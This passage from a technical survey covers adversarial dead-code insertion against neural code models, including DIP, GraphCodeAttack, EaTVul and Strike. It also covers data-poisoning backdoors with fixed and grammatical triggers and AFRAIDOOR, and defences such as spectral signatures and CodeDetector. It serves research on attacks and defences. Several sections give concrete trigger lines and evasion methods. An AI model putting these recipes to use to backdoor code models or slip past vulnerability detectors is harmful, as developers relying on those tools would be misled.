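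With gradient-chosen names, renaming a parameter hurt code2seq more than the dead branch did, which fits what Yefet and colleagues found for code2vec. But in seq2seq, the dead branch did more damage than any renaming. This difference from Yefet and colleagues' result could come from the test set as well as the model. They had removed methods with nothing to rename. If the other test set kept such methods, renaming couldn't affect them, while a dead branch can be inserted into any method.

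Picking the most harmful of the eight edits for each program lowered seq2seq's score to 23.3 and code2seq's to 24.6. Five edits in a row lowered them to 11.5 and 15.5. There are 32,768 possible sequences of five, so the researchers tried only ten random ones per program. They also proved that finding the best sequence is PSPACE-hard in general, so a fast method for all cases almost certainly doesn't exist. With ten sequences per program, making the sketches for 20,000 programs took ten minutes, and filling their holes took another two hours when the target was code2seq.

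### Choosing the place as well as the name

Ramakrishnan and colleagues inserted the dead branch at a random position. This would matter little for code2vec, which ignores order, but seq2seq processes tokens in order, so a line's effect might depend on its position. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, included the position in the search.

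They use the word "site" for anything in a program that an edit could change. One of their examples is this short Python function:

```
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

It has five sites, namely the two variables and three places where a new line could go. Each site *i* has a switch, *zᵢ*, which is 1 if the attacker uses the site and 0 if not. The attacker may turn on at most *k* switches. With tokens written as one-hot vectors, the token at each site becomes

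new token = (1 − *zᵢ*) × old token + *zᵢ* × replacement

During the search, the switches, like the entries for names, can take any value between 0 and 1, so a gradient can guide both. In the version that worked best, the attacker improves the switches with the names held constant, then the names with the switches held constant, and repeats this up to three times. The attacker then uses the final values as probabilities to draw a definite set of sites and names.

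Srikant and colleagues also found that the loss was jagged, so the gradient at one point could be a poor guide to the loss nearby. They therefore used randomised smoothing, averaging the loss over ten copies of the input, each with a small random shift.

They tested the attack on a seq2seq model, with the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues as the baseline. The baseline chooses its sites at random and uses a gradient only for the names. Success rates are in per cent:

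| Attack | Python, one site | Python, five sites | Java, one site | Java, five sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites, searched names | 19.87 | 37.50 | 22.93 | 33.16 |
| Searched sites and names | 23.16 | 43.53 | 25.95 | 33.41 |
| The same with smoothing | 30.25 | 51.68 | 29.08 | 40.53 |

Choosing the sites helped a little. It added about three points with one site, and with five sites it added six points in Python and almost nothing in Java. Smoothing, which the researchers applied only to the choice of names, added more than site selection in all four columns. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better search for names, although the paper emphasises the choice of site more. Additional sites brought diminishing returns. In Python, the success rate rose from about 50 per cent with five sites to about 60 per cent with twenty.

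These figures aren't comparable with the success rates for DAMP. Srikant and colleagues count the words in a predicted name, so changing a prediction from `getItem` to `getList` is half a success. They also pool six kinds of edit, only one of which is dead code, and choosing a site often means choosing which variable to rename. They don't report the effect of a dead branch's position separately. When they masked variable and parameter names during training, the one-site attack on Python still had a success rate of 31.43 per cent. The attack evidently doesn't depend on the model having learned from those names, but this result doesn't show how much the dead branch contributed.

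Another result from Srikant and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the earlier papers. When they chose both the sites and the tokens at random, the success rate was zero, even with five sites. They conclude that random edits have little effect and that an attacker needs a principled search. Yet Ramakrishnan and colleagues lowered the F1 score of a similar seq2seq model by 4.0 points with random names in a dead branch, and Yefet and colleagues changed 45 per cent of code2vec's predictions with random unused variables. Srikant and colleagues tested only functions that the model had named perfectly, which might have made the model harder to mislead, but Yefet and colleagues also tested only correct predictions.

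## Insertions borrowed from other programs or written by a language model

The gradient attacks on code2vec and seq2seq need the model's weights. Without them, an attacker has to test candidates one at a time, and there are too many possible names to test them all. The attacker can shorten the search by borrowing lines from other programs. A real line already contains names and operations that belong together, so it may push a classifier towards predicting the kind of program the line came from.

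*DIP* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2023) uses this idea in an attack that needs only the victim's predicted label. Its substitute model is the published CodeBERT, with no training on the victim's task.

### A borrowed line in four steps

1. **Score the positions.** The attacker inserts a block of ten "unknown word" tokens after one statement. CodeBERT summarises the program as a vector, ***r*** without the block and ***r′*** with it. The score of position *p* is the cosine of the angle between them, *Vₚ* = (***r*** · ***r′***) / (‖***r***‖ ‖***r′***‖). A low score means that an insertion there changes the summary a lot. The attacker scores every position this way and sorts them, lowest first. (Statements in the test programs averaged 9.7 tokens, hence the ten.)
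2. **Pick donor programs.** The attacker draws 30 programs at random from outside the victim's training and test data, and sorts them by the same cosine, least similar to the attacked program first.
3. **Take one line from each.** CodeBERT's attention scores show which tokens it weights most heavily. From each donor, the attacker takes the line containing the token with the highest score.
4. **Wrap the line and query the victim.** The attacker puts the line in quotation marks and assigns it to a new variable, named after the program's most used variable with `_2` added. The attacker tries all 30 lines at the best position, then moves to the next, and stops when the label changes.

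In one example, Na and colleagues attacked a Java method that rewrites an image file. The inserted line came from a program that reads from a web address:

`String out_2 = "r = new BufferedReader(new InputStreamReader(url.openStream()))";`

The compiler treats this only as text, so it doesn't matter that the method has no variable called `url`. The same code inside an `if (false)` branch wouldn't compile. The renaming attack ALERT failed on this method for a related reason. It changed the variable `out` to `url` everywhere, including in `System.out`, which became the non-existent `System.url`.

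DIP's programs compile only if the attacker escapes any quotation marks in the borrowed line and follows the usual restrictions on names and positions. Na and colleagues' claim that the programs always compile is therefore too strong.

### Success rates and query counts

The researchers attacked nine classifiers, which they had built by fine-tuning three pre-trained models on each of three tasks. The models were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT (which also learns how values flow between variables) and CodeT5 (which can generate text as well as read it). They compared DIP with ALERT and with MHM, an older attack that renames variables by random sampling. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the three models for each task, and the average number of queries.

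| Attack | Clone detection | Defect detection | Authorship | All nine | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIP | 38.4 | 48.0 | 45.5 | 43.9 | 106 |
| ALERT | 19.9 | 41.7 | 40.7 | 34.1 | 440 |
| MHM | 9.7 | 39.3 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 538 |

DIP's lead in success rate comes largely from clone detection. The lead was much smaller on defect detection, where DIP and MHM almost tied against CodeT5, at 49.7 and 49.3 per cent.

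These rates look low partly because Na and colleagues divide by all test programs, including those the victim model had already misclassified. Their CodeBERT defect detector classified only 63.3 per cent of functions correctly, so DIP's 44.6 per cent success rate against it corresponds to about 70 per cent of the functions it could have flipped.

The query counts cover only successful attacks. A failed attack on a method with 20 insertion points uses 600 queries, because the attacker tries 30 lines at each point. DIP also spends time scoring positions and donors before the first query. It used a quarter to a fifth as many queries as the renaming attacks but still took about half as long.

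*HogVul* (2026), which proposes a rival attack on vulnerability detectors, reports new runs of DIP and ALERT that are less favourable to DIP. DIP did better than ALERT against a GraphCodeBERT detector (59.59 per cent against 46.15) but much worse against a CodeT5 one (53.05 against 81.51). Averaged over all the detectors, the two attacks were less than a point apart, so borrowed dead code is not reliably stronger than renaming.

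### What each step contributes

Na and colleagues replaced each of DIP's choices with a random one and attacked the CodeBERT clone detector again:

| Version | Success rate (per cent) | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full DIP | 46.7 | 19.9 |
| Random positions | 46.7 | 29.6 |
| Donors chosen without the similarity score | 45.2 | 26.0 |
| Random line from each donor | 47.0 | 110.3 |

They conclude that every change lowered the success rate, but in their own figures random positions made no difference and random lines did very slightly better. This follows from the design of the search, because if the attacker tries every line at every position before giving up, the order can affect how soon the attack succeeds but not whether it does. Choosing the most attended line does change which lines are available, but its benefit was also speed, as it took less than a fifth of the queries.

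The content of the string still matters. Ten consecutive tokens from a donor succeeded on 42.7 per cent of programs, but ten tokens picked from scattered places succeeded on only 21.1 per cent. An English passage about wanting to fool the model succeeded on 0.1 per cent, which Na and colleagues suggest is because models are used to English inside strings. The comparison is a little unfair, since the attacker could try 30 pieces of code but only one English text, but the gap is so large that the unused string variable alone can't explain much of the attack's success.

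Against this clone detector, a random line of real code worked as often as a carefully chosen one if the attacker could make about a hundred queries. This result is also relevant to Srikant and colleagues' conclusion that random edits have little effect.

### Reusing an example on another model

An attacker can avoid most queries by preparing examples on one model and submitting them to another. Na and colleagues tried this on clone detection, using only examples that had fooled the model they were made for. The table gives the percentage that also fooled each of the other models.

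| Made for | Tested on CodeBERT | Tested on GraphCodeBERT | Tested on CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | – | 31.3 | 22.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 12.6 | – | 17.8 |
| CodeT5 | 24.8 | 29.3 | – |

Ordinary mistakes probably explain only a small part of this, because all three clone detectors were at least 97 per cent accurate. Yefet and colleagues, by contrast, had found no significant evidence that names chosen using one model's gradients also worked against other models.

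DIP may transfer better because it doesn't fit the inserted line closely to the victim. The same copy of CodeBERT proposes the positions and lines for every victim, and the victim only determines when the search stops. Even so, between two thirds and seven eighths of the examples failed on the new model, so an attacker with a single attempt would usually fail.

### Mined patterns with blanks to fill

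DIP borrows lines without first identifying which code the victim model associates with which label. GraphCodeAttack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), starts by identifying these associations. The attacker runs a collection of programs through the victim, groups them by predicted label, and looks for syntax-tree fragments that are common in one group and rare in the other.

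A fragment's score is the number of pairs of programs, one from each group, that it fails to distinguish because both programs contain it or both lack it. Suppose each group has ten programs, and a fragment occurs in eight "vulnerable" ones and one "clean" one. Both programs contain it in 8 × 1 pairs and both lack it in 2 × 9, so it fails on 26 of the 100 pairs. A fragment that occurs in half of each group fails on 50. The mining algorithm looks for a set of fragments with as few failures as possible.

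To attack a new program, the attacker deletes each statement in turn, measures how much the victim's confidence falls, and inserts a pattern next to the statement whose deletion lowered it most. Unlike DIP, this step needs confidence scores. To choose the pattern, the attacker uses a decision tree trained to predict the victim's label from the patterns in a program, and selects the missing pattern most likely to change that label.

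A mined pattern is only a shape, such as an `if` statement containing a comparison. The attacker leaves blanks for the names and operators, and a separate CodeBERT model fills them in from the surrounding code. In a C function with variables called `size` and `limit`, the result might be:

`if (false && (size > limit)) { size = limit; }`

The added `false &&` keeps the branch from running. Patterns without a condition go inside a dead block. The attacker parses the result with Tree-sitter and, if there is a syntax error, asks for new fillings up to five times. Parsing doesn't check whether a variable called `limit` exists, so some of these programs may not compile.

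Nguyen and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT classifiers on the three tasks that Na and colleagues used, with a limit of 2,000 queries and 100 seconds per program. Their attack succeeded 58 per cent of the time on average over the six classifiers, compared with about 44 per cent for both ALERT and CARROT. CARROT can insert handwritten dead code, but they used a version that only renames variables, because it was the strongest against models of this type, so the result doesn't show how much better mined patterns are than handwritten ones.

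The exception was clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, where GraphCodeAttack succeeded on only 5.3 per cent of programs, fewer than either renaming attack. DIP had a success rate of 36.6 per cent on the same kind of model, so inserted code can evidently fool it, although the test programs may differ. The time limit could be one reason for GraphCodeAttack's lower rate, since it has to run two models, but the paper doesn't test this.

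The attack also adds a lot of text. Against the CodeBERT vulnerability detector, Nguyen and colleagues inserted 56 tokens on average into C functions that were often short. The average change rate (modified tokens divided by function length) was 57 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for ALERT.

### Lines written by a language model

A general-purpose language model can write the dead code. In *EaTVul*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to make vulnerable C functions look safe. They trained a substitute detector on public data and found the harmless functions closest to its decision boundary. They then listed the tokens that received the most attention in those functions, such as `const`, `strstr` and `sscanf`, and asked ChatGPT for snippets of fewer than eight lines that used these tokens without affecting the program.

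For each attack, a genetic algorithm chose which snippets to insert from a pool, repeatedly selecting and recombining promising candidates. In one example, the detector went from 93.2 per cent confidence that a function was vulnerable to 87.4 per cent confidence that it wasn't. Liu and colleagues report success rates above 83 per cent for snippet sizes above 2, and 100 per cent in most cases at size 4.

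ChatGPT wrote those snippets before the attacker had chosen a program to put them in. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write new lines for each program. Their attack, Strike, uses Tree-sitter to divide a program into small blocks, such as a declaration or a loop, and sends the blocks to OpenChat-3.5, an open-weight language model. Strike prompts the model for one to four extra lines that resemble a developer's temporary checks. The lines may read existing variables but may not change them, call other methods, print anything or affect the program's flow.

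For a loop that sorts `array`, the model might add:

`boolean outOfOrder = array[j] > array[j + 1];`

This line runs, unlike a line in an `if (false)` branch, but nothing uses its result.

The attacker asks for ten versions of each block, discards those with syntax errors, and keeps the five whose CodeBERT-style vectors are closest to the original's. The attacker then tests three candidate programs on the victim. If any of them lowers the victim's confidence in the right label, the attacker keeps the one that lowers it most and adds insertions to its other blocks. After two batches in a row without improvement, the attacker tests fewer candidates at a time and eventually stops.

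If dead code alone doesn't change the label, Strike rewrites loops and conditions, then reorders statements and finally renames identifiers. Its overall success rates therefore reflect all of these changes, not just dead code. Across three victim models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and the left-to-right generator CodeGPT), the rates averaged 35.50 per cent on clone detection and 98.54 per cent on vulnerability detection. The average was 73.51 per cent on code summarisation, where the model writes a description of a program and an attack succeeds if that description no longer shares any four-word sequence with the reference description.

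Duan and colleagues also ran the attack without some of its parts. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the three tasks.

| Version | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 76.95 | 65.86 | 64.74 |
| Without dead code | 67.04 | 61.38 | 58.15 |
| Without any structural edits | 63.04 | 53.23 | 48.38 |
| Without renaming | 28.89 | 29.31 | 37.52 |

Adding dead code to the other edits raised the attack's success rate by 4 to 10 percentage points, while adding renaming raised it by 27 to 48. The version without renaming still included loop rewriting and reordering, so the dead code alone must have succeeded on fewer than about 29 to 38 per cent of programs.

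Using a more capable language model to write the insertions didn't consistently make the attack more successful. Replacing OpenChat with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano raised the success rate against the CodeGPT clone detector from 32.45 to 34.69 per cent, but lowered it against the CodeGPT vulnerability detector from 98.82 to 91.54 per cent. In the vulnerability test, the number of queries per program also fell, from about 1,409 to 332.

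### Checking lines that nobody wrote by hand

An attacker can check a fixed template once but has to check each insertion written by a language model, because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt.

For dead code, Duan and colleagues checked that the original statements were unchanged and that the new lines didn't assign to existing names, call functions or jump elsewhere. The insertions passed in 98.72 per cent of cases, failed in 0.61 per cent, and remained unverified in the rest. These rules would still allow `int first = array[0];`, which can crash.

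The researchers therefore also ran some of the altered programs. For vulnerability detection they report using Juliet, a collection of small C programs with known flaws. They put each altered function back into its full program, compiled it and compared its behaviour with the original's. A vulnerable program had to fail as before, and a harmless one had to produce the same output. About 88 per cent of the cases gave a usable result, and in more than 98 per cent of those the behaviour was unchanged. Counting only attacks that preserved behaviour lowered the success rates by 1.1 to 1.5 points. The tests covered programs with all of Strike's edits, so they don't give a separate failure rate for dead code.

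Duan and colleagues report the same training, validation and test set sizes, and the same CodeBERT accuracy of 63.76 per cent, as Nguyen and colleagues report for the Devign dataset. Duan and colleagues don't explain this, so it is unclear which dataset their vulnerability results describe.

### What still repeats

Attackers vary the inserted text partly to make it more effective and partly to make it harder for a defender to recognise. These attacks differ a great deal in how recognisable their insertions are.

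DIP borrows a different line each time but always stores it as a string in a local variable that nothing reads. A defender can therefore look for unread strings that contain code, without knowing which line was borrowed. Na and colleagues acknowledge that a dead-code detector could filter out these strings, but they argue that detection would be very hard because the general problem is undecidable and a careless tool might delete global variables. But a linter can find an unread local variable like DIP's.

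GraphCodeAttack's insertions vary more in their names than in their structure. A single control-flow pattern appeared in 98.7 per cent of the successful attacks on the CodeBERT authorship classifier. In those on the CodeBERT vulnerability detector, one pattern appeared in 86.4 per cent and another in 80.7 per cent. The attacker mines patterns from the victim model's own predictions, and the same few patterns recur in the predictions of any one model. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the varied text filling these patterns may be why their attack remained hard to defend against after retraining.

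The attacker draws Liu and colleagues' snippets from a pool, so they can recur word for word. Strike comes closest to having no template. Its insertions share no particular words or wrapper, only the property that nothing else in the program depends on them. To find them, a defender would have to analyse how the program uses its variables rather than search for a phrase.

Writing insertions with a language model takes more computation. Strike made between 3.7 and 5.4 requests to the language model per program, depending on the task, and sent an average of 906 queries to the CodeBERT clone detector. DIP used 19.9 queries against the same type of classifier. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Strike's average includes failed attacks, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

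### Whether the inserted code looks natural

Unusual code may not matter if only a classifier processes it, but it matters more when a developer also reviews the change. Na and colleagues put compilability ahead of naturalness, while other researchers treat naturalness as a requirement. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, criticise dead-code insertion as unnatural, especially when the attacker adds a lot of it. Their attack, CODA, rewrites existing statements and renames variables so that the program resembles others with a different label.

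Four people with programming experience rated how natural the altered programs looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. CODA and ALERT both scored about 4.5, while CARROT scored 2.94. CARROT's rules include dead code but also allow unsuitable variable names, so either could have lowered its score. *NatGVD* (2025) describes its rewriting rules as more natural than earlier methods that add "dead and illegible code". The ten participants in its user study approved of the new rules but did not judge any dead code.

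The interviews in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) give a more useful standard. Developers considered an edit unnatural if it made code harder to read or broke the conventions of the surrounding code. DIP's example would probably fail both tests, since a programmer has little reason to store a line of networking code as text in a method that writes images.

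Na and colleagues measured quality with CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two programs. DIP averaged 0.88 out of 1, ahead of ALERT at 0.76. According to *HogVul*, DIP scores high mainly because unreachable code leaves the original program almost intact. An absurd line can score as well as a plausible one if it is short.

Duan and colleagues prompt a language model for lines that a developer might have written. In their study, 12 people each rated 330 pairs of programs, and Strike scored high for naturalness while CODA scored lower. They suggest that CODA scored lower because it inserts blocks from other programs, but Tian and colleagues describe CODA as rewriting and renaming code that is already there. The raters also saw finished examples that could combine several kinds of edit, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the lines written by the model any better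 than Tian and colleagues' study isolated the effect of CARROT's dead code.

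## How a model learns a repeated template from poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data has reason to insert the same code into every poisoned program, because a model learns a trigger most easily if it never changes. But the repeated code also stands out to a defender who checks the data. An attacker who wants to fool a finished model instead has good reason to vary the inserted code from program to program.

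### Why repetition makes a signal

Suppose an attacker adds the same template to a share *e* of the programs in a training set, and the other programs contain it by chance at a rate *q*. A program that contains the template then comes from the attacker with probability

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*q*)

The probability that a program containing the template is poisoned depends heavily on *q*, the share of clean programs that contain it. For example, if the attacker alters 1 per cent of programs and one clean program in 100,000 contains the template, the probability is about 0.999. If one clean program in 100 contains it, the probability drops to about 0.50. When all the poisoned programs carry the attacker's label, a rare template predicts that label almost perfectly. A model can therefore fit every poisoned example by learning the template, without learning anything about what those programs do.

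The attacker can also split the insertions among many forms of dead code. If 1 per cent of 500,000 training programs are poisoned using 1,000 equally common forms, each form appears in only five of the 5,000 poisoned programs. If each form also appears in one clean program in 100,000, or about five programs, it again predicts the attacker's label only about half the time. But the forms may share a feature, such as comparing `random()` with a negative number. That feature would appear in all 5,000 poisoned programs and almost no others, so a model that can detect it could again predict the attacker's label with a probability near 0.999.

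*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* includes a test of how *q* affects a real model. Ye and colleagues poisoned a CodeBERT defect detector using naming styles that also occur in clean code, such as joining words with underscores. The attack's success rate fell as the style became more common in clean code, and averaged less than 50 per cent once 60 per cent of clean functions had it. With that much overlap and 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the formula gives a probability of only 8 per cent. A defect detector has just two labels and makes many mistakes anyway, so a success rate near 50 per cent may have little to do with the trigger.

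A rare trigger isn't always effective, though. Only 0.44 per cent of the C programs that Ye and colleagues surveyed use `i += 1` to increase a counter. Yet with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, this trigger worked on 25 per cent of functions, while dead code worked on 99.85 per cent. One reason may be that `i`, `+=` and `1` are all common, so the model has to notice an unusual combination of familiar pieces. The researchers also measured how far the model's loss on poisoned examples fell in the first few passes through the data. In defect detection, it fell by 68 per cent for dead code, the largest drop among the 15 triggers. Across all 15, larger early drops correlated strongly with higher final success rates (0.79 for defect detection and 0.84 for clone detection).

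### A fixed line and a random grammar

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested whether a model needs the exact text to repeat. They poisoned training sets for method naming, one with about 490,000 Java methods and one with about 408,000 Python functions. Their fixed trigger was the same line at the top of every poisoned method, shown here in Python:

`if random() < 0: print("fail")`

Their grammatical trigger was a line drawn at random for each method, as follows:

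1. Choose `if` or `while`.
2. Choose `random()`, or the sine, cosine, exponential or square root of a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Choose a comparison sign and a number between −100 and 100, with two decimal places, that make the condition false.
4. Choose whether the body prints a message or raises an exception, and pick the message from 12 words such as `crash` and `flag` or make it a random string of four letters.

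One draw might be:

`while sqrt(0.42) > 57.13: print("flag")`

This is close to a template with several parts that vary. The number in step 3 has about 20,000 possible values, and poisoning 1 per cent of the Java data takes only about 5,000 methods, so few lines would repeat exactly. But each line still contains a mathematical function, an impossible comparison and a short message. The models' vocabulary held only 15,000 input tokens, so many of the random numbers could have reached the models as the same "unknown" token, which would have made the lines look even more alike.

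The training set contained both the poisoned copies and the originals, so some methods appeared twice, once with the right name and once with the inserted line and the wrong name. Since the line was the only difference between the two versions' code, it should be particularly easy for the model to learn.

The trained models were a seq2seq model, which read at most 128 tokens of each method, and a code2seq model. The attacker's static target was the name `create entry` for every triggered method, and the dynamic target was the method's usual name with the word `new` in front. The table gives success rates in per cent.

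| Target | Trigger | Share poisoned | seq2seq, Java | seq2seq, Python | code2seq, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Fixed | 1 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 93.6 |
| Static | Grammatical | 1 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 94.6 |
| Dynamic | Fixed | 10 | 69.8 | 17.7 | 65.8 |
| Dynamic | Grammatical | 10 | 67.9 | 17.3 | 59.0 |

The grammatical trigger was almost as effective as the fixed one, and slightly more effective against code2seq with a static target, so the models had evidently learned something more general than a single line of text. Their performance on clean methods hardly changed. The seq2seq model's F1 score on Java was 36.4 without poisoning, and 37.3 and 36.8 with the two static triggers at 1 per cent poisoning, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

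The dynamic target was much harder to install, presumably because the model has to recognise the trigger and still predict the rest of the function's name. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi suggest that the dynamic target did so badly in Python because Python functions are harder to name to begin with.

### How spectral signatures find poisoned programs

If a model uses a trigger to choose its answer, the trigger must leave some trace in the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes along the way. In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry proposed a method to find this trace in image classifiers, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted it to code. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, deletes the programs with the most suspicious representations, and trains a new model on the rest.

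Let ***r***ᵢ be the vector that represents program *i* inside the model, and ***m*** the average of these vectors over the whole training set. The defender looks for the direction in which the vectors vary most. This is the unit vector ***v*** that gives the largest possible value to the sum of ((***r***ᵢ − ***m***) · ***v***)² over all programs. If the vectors ***r***ᵢ − ***m*** form the rows of a matrix, ***v*** is the matrix's top right singular vector. The suspicion score of a program is its own term in the sum:

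*s*ᵢ = ((***r***ᵢ − ***m***) · ***v***)²

Why should this direction have anything to do with the trigger? Suppose the trigger shifts the poisoned programs as a group, so that their centre is a distance *D* from the centre of the clean ones. With a share *e* poisoned, the overall average lies *eD* from the clean centre and (1 − *e*)*D* from the poisoned centre. The gap between the groups then adds

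(1 − *e*)(*eD*)² + *e*((1 − *e*)*D*)² = *e*(1 − *e*)*D*²

to the variance along the line that joins them. If this is larger than the variance in any other direction, ***v*** points roughly along the line. The poisoned programs then get much higher scores, because they lie much further from the average. At 1 per cent poisoning they are 99 times as far away as the clean centre.

Programs also vary for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as their length. Suppose, again only for illustration, that *D* is 10 and the strongest natural variation has a variance of 3. At 5 per cent poisoning, the gap contributes a variance of 4.75, so ***v*** aligns with the trigger. At 1 per cent, it contributes only 0.99, so ***v*** aligns with the natural variation instead and the method uses the wrong direction.

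Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's solution was to use the top *k* directions, ***v***₁ to ***v***ₖ, and combine the results:

*s*ᵢ = √( ((***r***ᵢ − ***m***) · ***v***₁)² + … + ((***r***ᵢ − ***m***) · ***v***ₖ)² )

In the 1 per cent example, suppose the first direction follows natural variation and the second follows the trigger. A poisoned program might lie 0.5 from the average along the first direction and 9.9 along the second, while an unusually long clean program might lie 3 along the first and −0.1 along the second. Using the squared distance along the first direction alone, the clean program looks more suspicious, scoring 9 against 0.25 for the poisoned one. Using the combined distance along both directions, the poisoned program scores 9.9 and the clean one 3.0.

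Increasing *k* can make detection worse, because each extra direction can also raise the scores of clean programs that are unusual in harmless ways. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that this sometimes happened, and settled on ten directions. They deleted the highest-scoring programs, up to 1.5 times the poisoned share. This assumes that the defender knows roughly how much of the data the attacker has poisoned.

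### What detection caught, and what it left

The researchers took the vectors from two places in the model. The first is the encoder output, which summarises the whole program before the model predicts anything. The second is the context vector, a weighted average of the parts of the program the model attends to as it predicts one word of the name, so a three-word name has three context vectors. When context vectors are used, a program's score is the highest score among its context vectors.

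The table shows the percentage of poisoned programs removed for the static target. The number in brackets is the attack's success rate after retraining.

| Model and data | Trigger | Share poisoned | Encoder output | Context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java | Fixed | 1 | 99.6 (0) | 0 (99.9) |
| seq2seq, Java | Grammatical | 1 | 3.9 (about 98) | 0 (98.0) |
| seq2seq, Java | Grammatical | 5 | 99.9 (0) | 100 (0) |
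| seq2seq, Python | Grammatical | 1 | 99.8 (0) | 35.7 (93.5) |
| code2seq, Java | Fixed | 1 | 0 (92.2) | 64.5 (88.6) |
| code2seq, Java | Grammatical | 1 | 0 (93.9) | 34.2 (92.8) |
| code2seq, Java | Grammatical | 5 | 6.0 (97.9) | 96.0 (31.6) |

For seq2seq on Java with 1 per cent poisoning, nearly every fixed trigger could be detected from the encoder output, but almost none of the grammatical ones could. This would be expected if the varied lines shift the programs less consistently, which makes *D* smaller. Raising the poisoning rate to 5 per cent makes the term *e*(1 − *e*)*D*² almost five times as large, and detection rose to 99.9 per cent. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because triggers from the same grammar were easy to detect in Python at 1 per cent.

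For code2seq, the encoder output was nearly useless because it is a plain average over the paths in the syntax tree. The inserted line supplies only some of those paths, so averaging dilutes its effect. The context vectors worked better because the attention mechanism can still give the trigger's paths a large weight when the model predicts the name.

Scoring each method by its highest-scoring context vector matters most for dynamic targets, where the trigger may affect only the word `new`. When 10 per cent of the Java data was poisoned with a fixed trigger, this approach exposed 97.7 per cent of the poisoned methods, but averaging each method's context vectors first exposed only 41.2 per cent. Input word vectors, before the model had processed them, did no better than chance.

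Removing most of the poisoned programs may not be enough. In one Python test, detection removed 56.6 per cent of the fixed triggers from a seq2seq training set with 1 per cent poisoning. About 1,800 poisoned functions remained, and the attack still succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time. Removing 96 per cent of the grammatical triggers from the code2seq data at 5 per cent poisoning still left about 1,000, and the attack worked on nearly a third of methods.

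### A different snippet in every poisoned program

The grammar still produces lines of one general kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, went further with CodePoisoner, a set of four ways to make poisoned examples. One of them inserts fixed dead code such as `int ret_val_ = 1726;`. Another gives the language model CodeGPT the first part of a program and inserts whatever it writes next, so every poisoned program can get a different snippet. (These snippets aren't necessarily dead code. Li and colleagues allowed them to change what the program does, because nobody runs the programs in a training set.)

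When 2 per cent of the training data was poisoned, attacks using fixed dead code succeeded at least 99.4 per cent of the time on defect detection, clone detection and code repair. Attacks using snippets written by CodeGPT succeeded 98.25 per cent of the time against a CodeBERT defect detector and 89.38 per cent against a smaller network trained from scratch. Li and colleagues think the models had learned to recognise CodeGPT's general style. The words their detector flagged as suspicious were ones CodeGPT used often, which gives this explanation some support.

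CodeDetector looks for trigger words instead of unusual vectors. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and lists the influential words using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. The defender then inserts each listed word into every program in a test set. If a word lowers the model's performance by 30 per cent or more, CodeDetector treats it as a trigger and flags every training program that contains it.

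Li and colleagues compared the detector with ONION, a defence from natural language processing that deletes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes more predictable to a language model. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned programs that the detector flags.

| Trigger | CodeDetector precision | CodeDetector recall | ONION precision | ONION recall |
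|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed identifier | 89.4 | 100 | 2.1 | 56.1 |
| Fixed dead code | 73.5 | 100 | 1.8 | 47.1 |
| CodeGPT snippet | 37.7 | 40.8 | 0.4 | 10.5 |

CodeDetector found all the fixed dead code, but for every 100 poisoned programs it also flagged about 36 clean ones. It splits a trigger into words, so it can flag a clean program that contains one of them. The test triggers used odd names such as `testo_init`. A trigger made entirely of common words, such as `random` and `fail`, would probably cause more false alarms.

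CodeDetector missed about 59 per cent of the programs poisoned with CodeGPT snippets. Removing the programs it caught would leave poisoned programs at a little over 1 per cent of the data, a level at which Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's grammatical triggers worked well. ONION did practically no better than flagging programs at random, which would give a precision of 2 per cent.

Code may still be predictable enough for a better version of ONION's approach to work. In 2025, Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed KillBadCode, a lightweight method that also relies on how predictable code is to a language model, a property called naturalness.

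### Triggers made from adversarial names

An attacker can also give each program a different trigger by changing existing names in its code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls this an adaptive trigger. Its attack, AFRAIDOOR, inserts no dead code, but researchers usually compare dead-code triggers with it.

The attacker first trains a small recurrent network on clean data. To poison a program, the attacker uses this network's gradient to choose new variable names, much as in a targeted DAMP attack. For each variable, the attacker averages the gradient over all the places where it occurs. The attacker then adds the program to the training data with their chosen label.

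The chosen names differ between programs, but they have a feature in common because they all push the small network towards the same label. They also keep the poisoned programs closer to clean programs with that label, which should make the two harder to separate.

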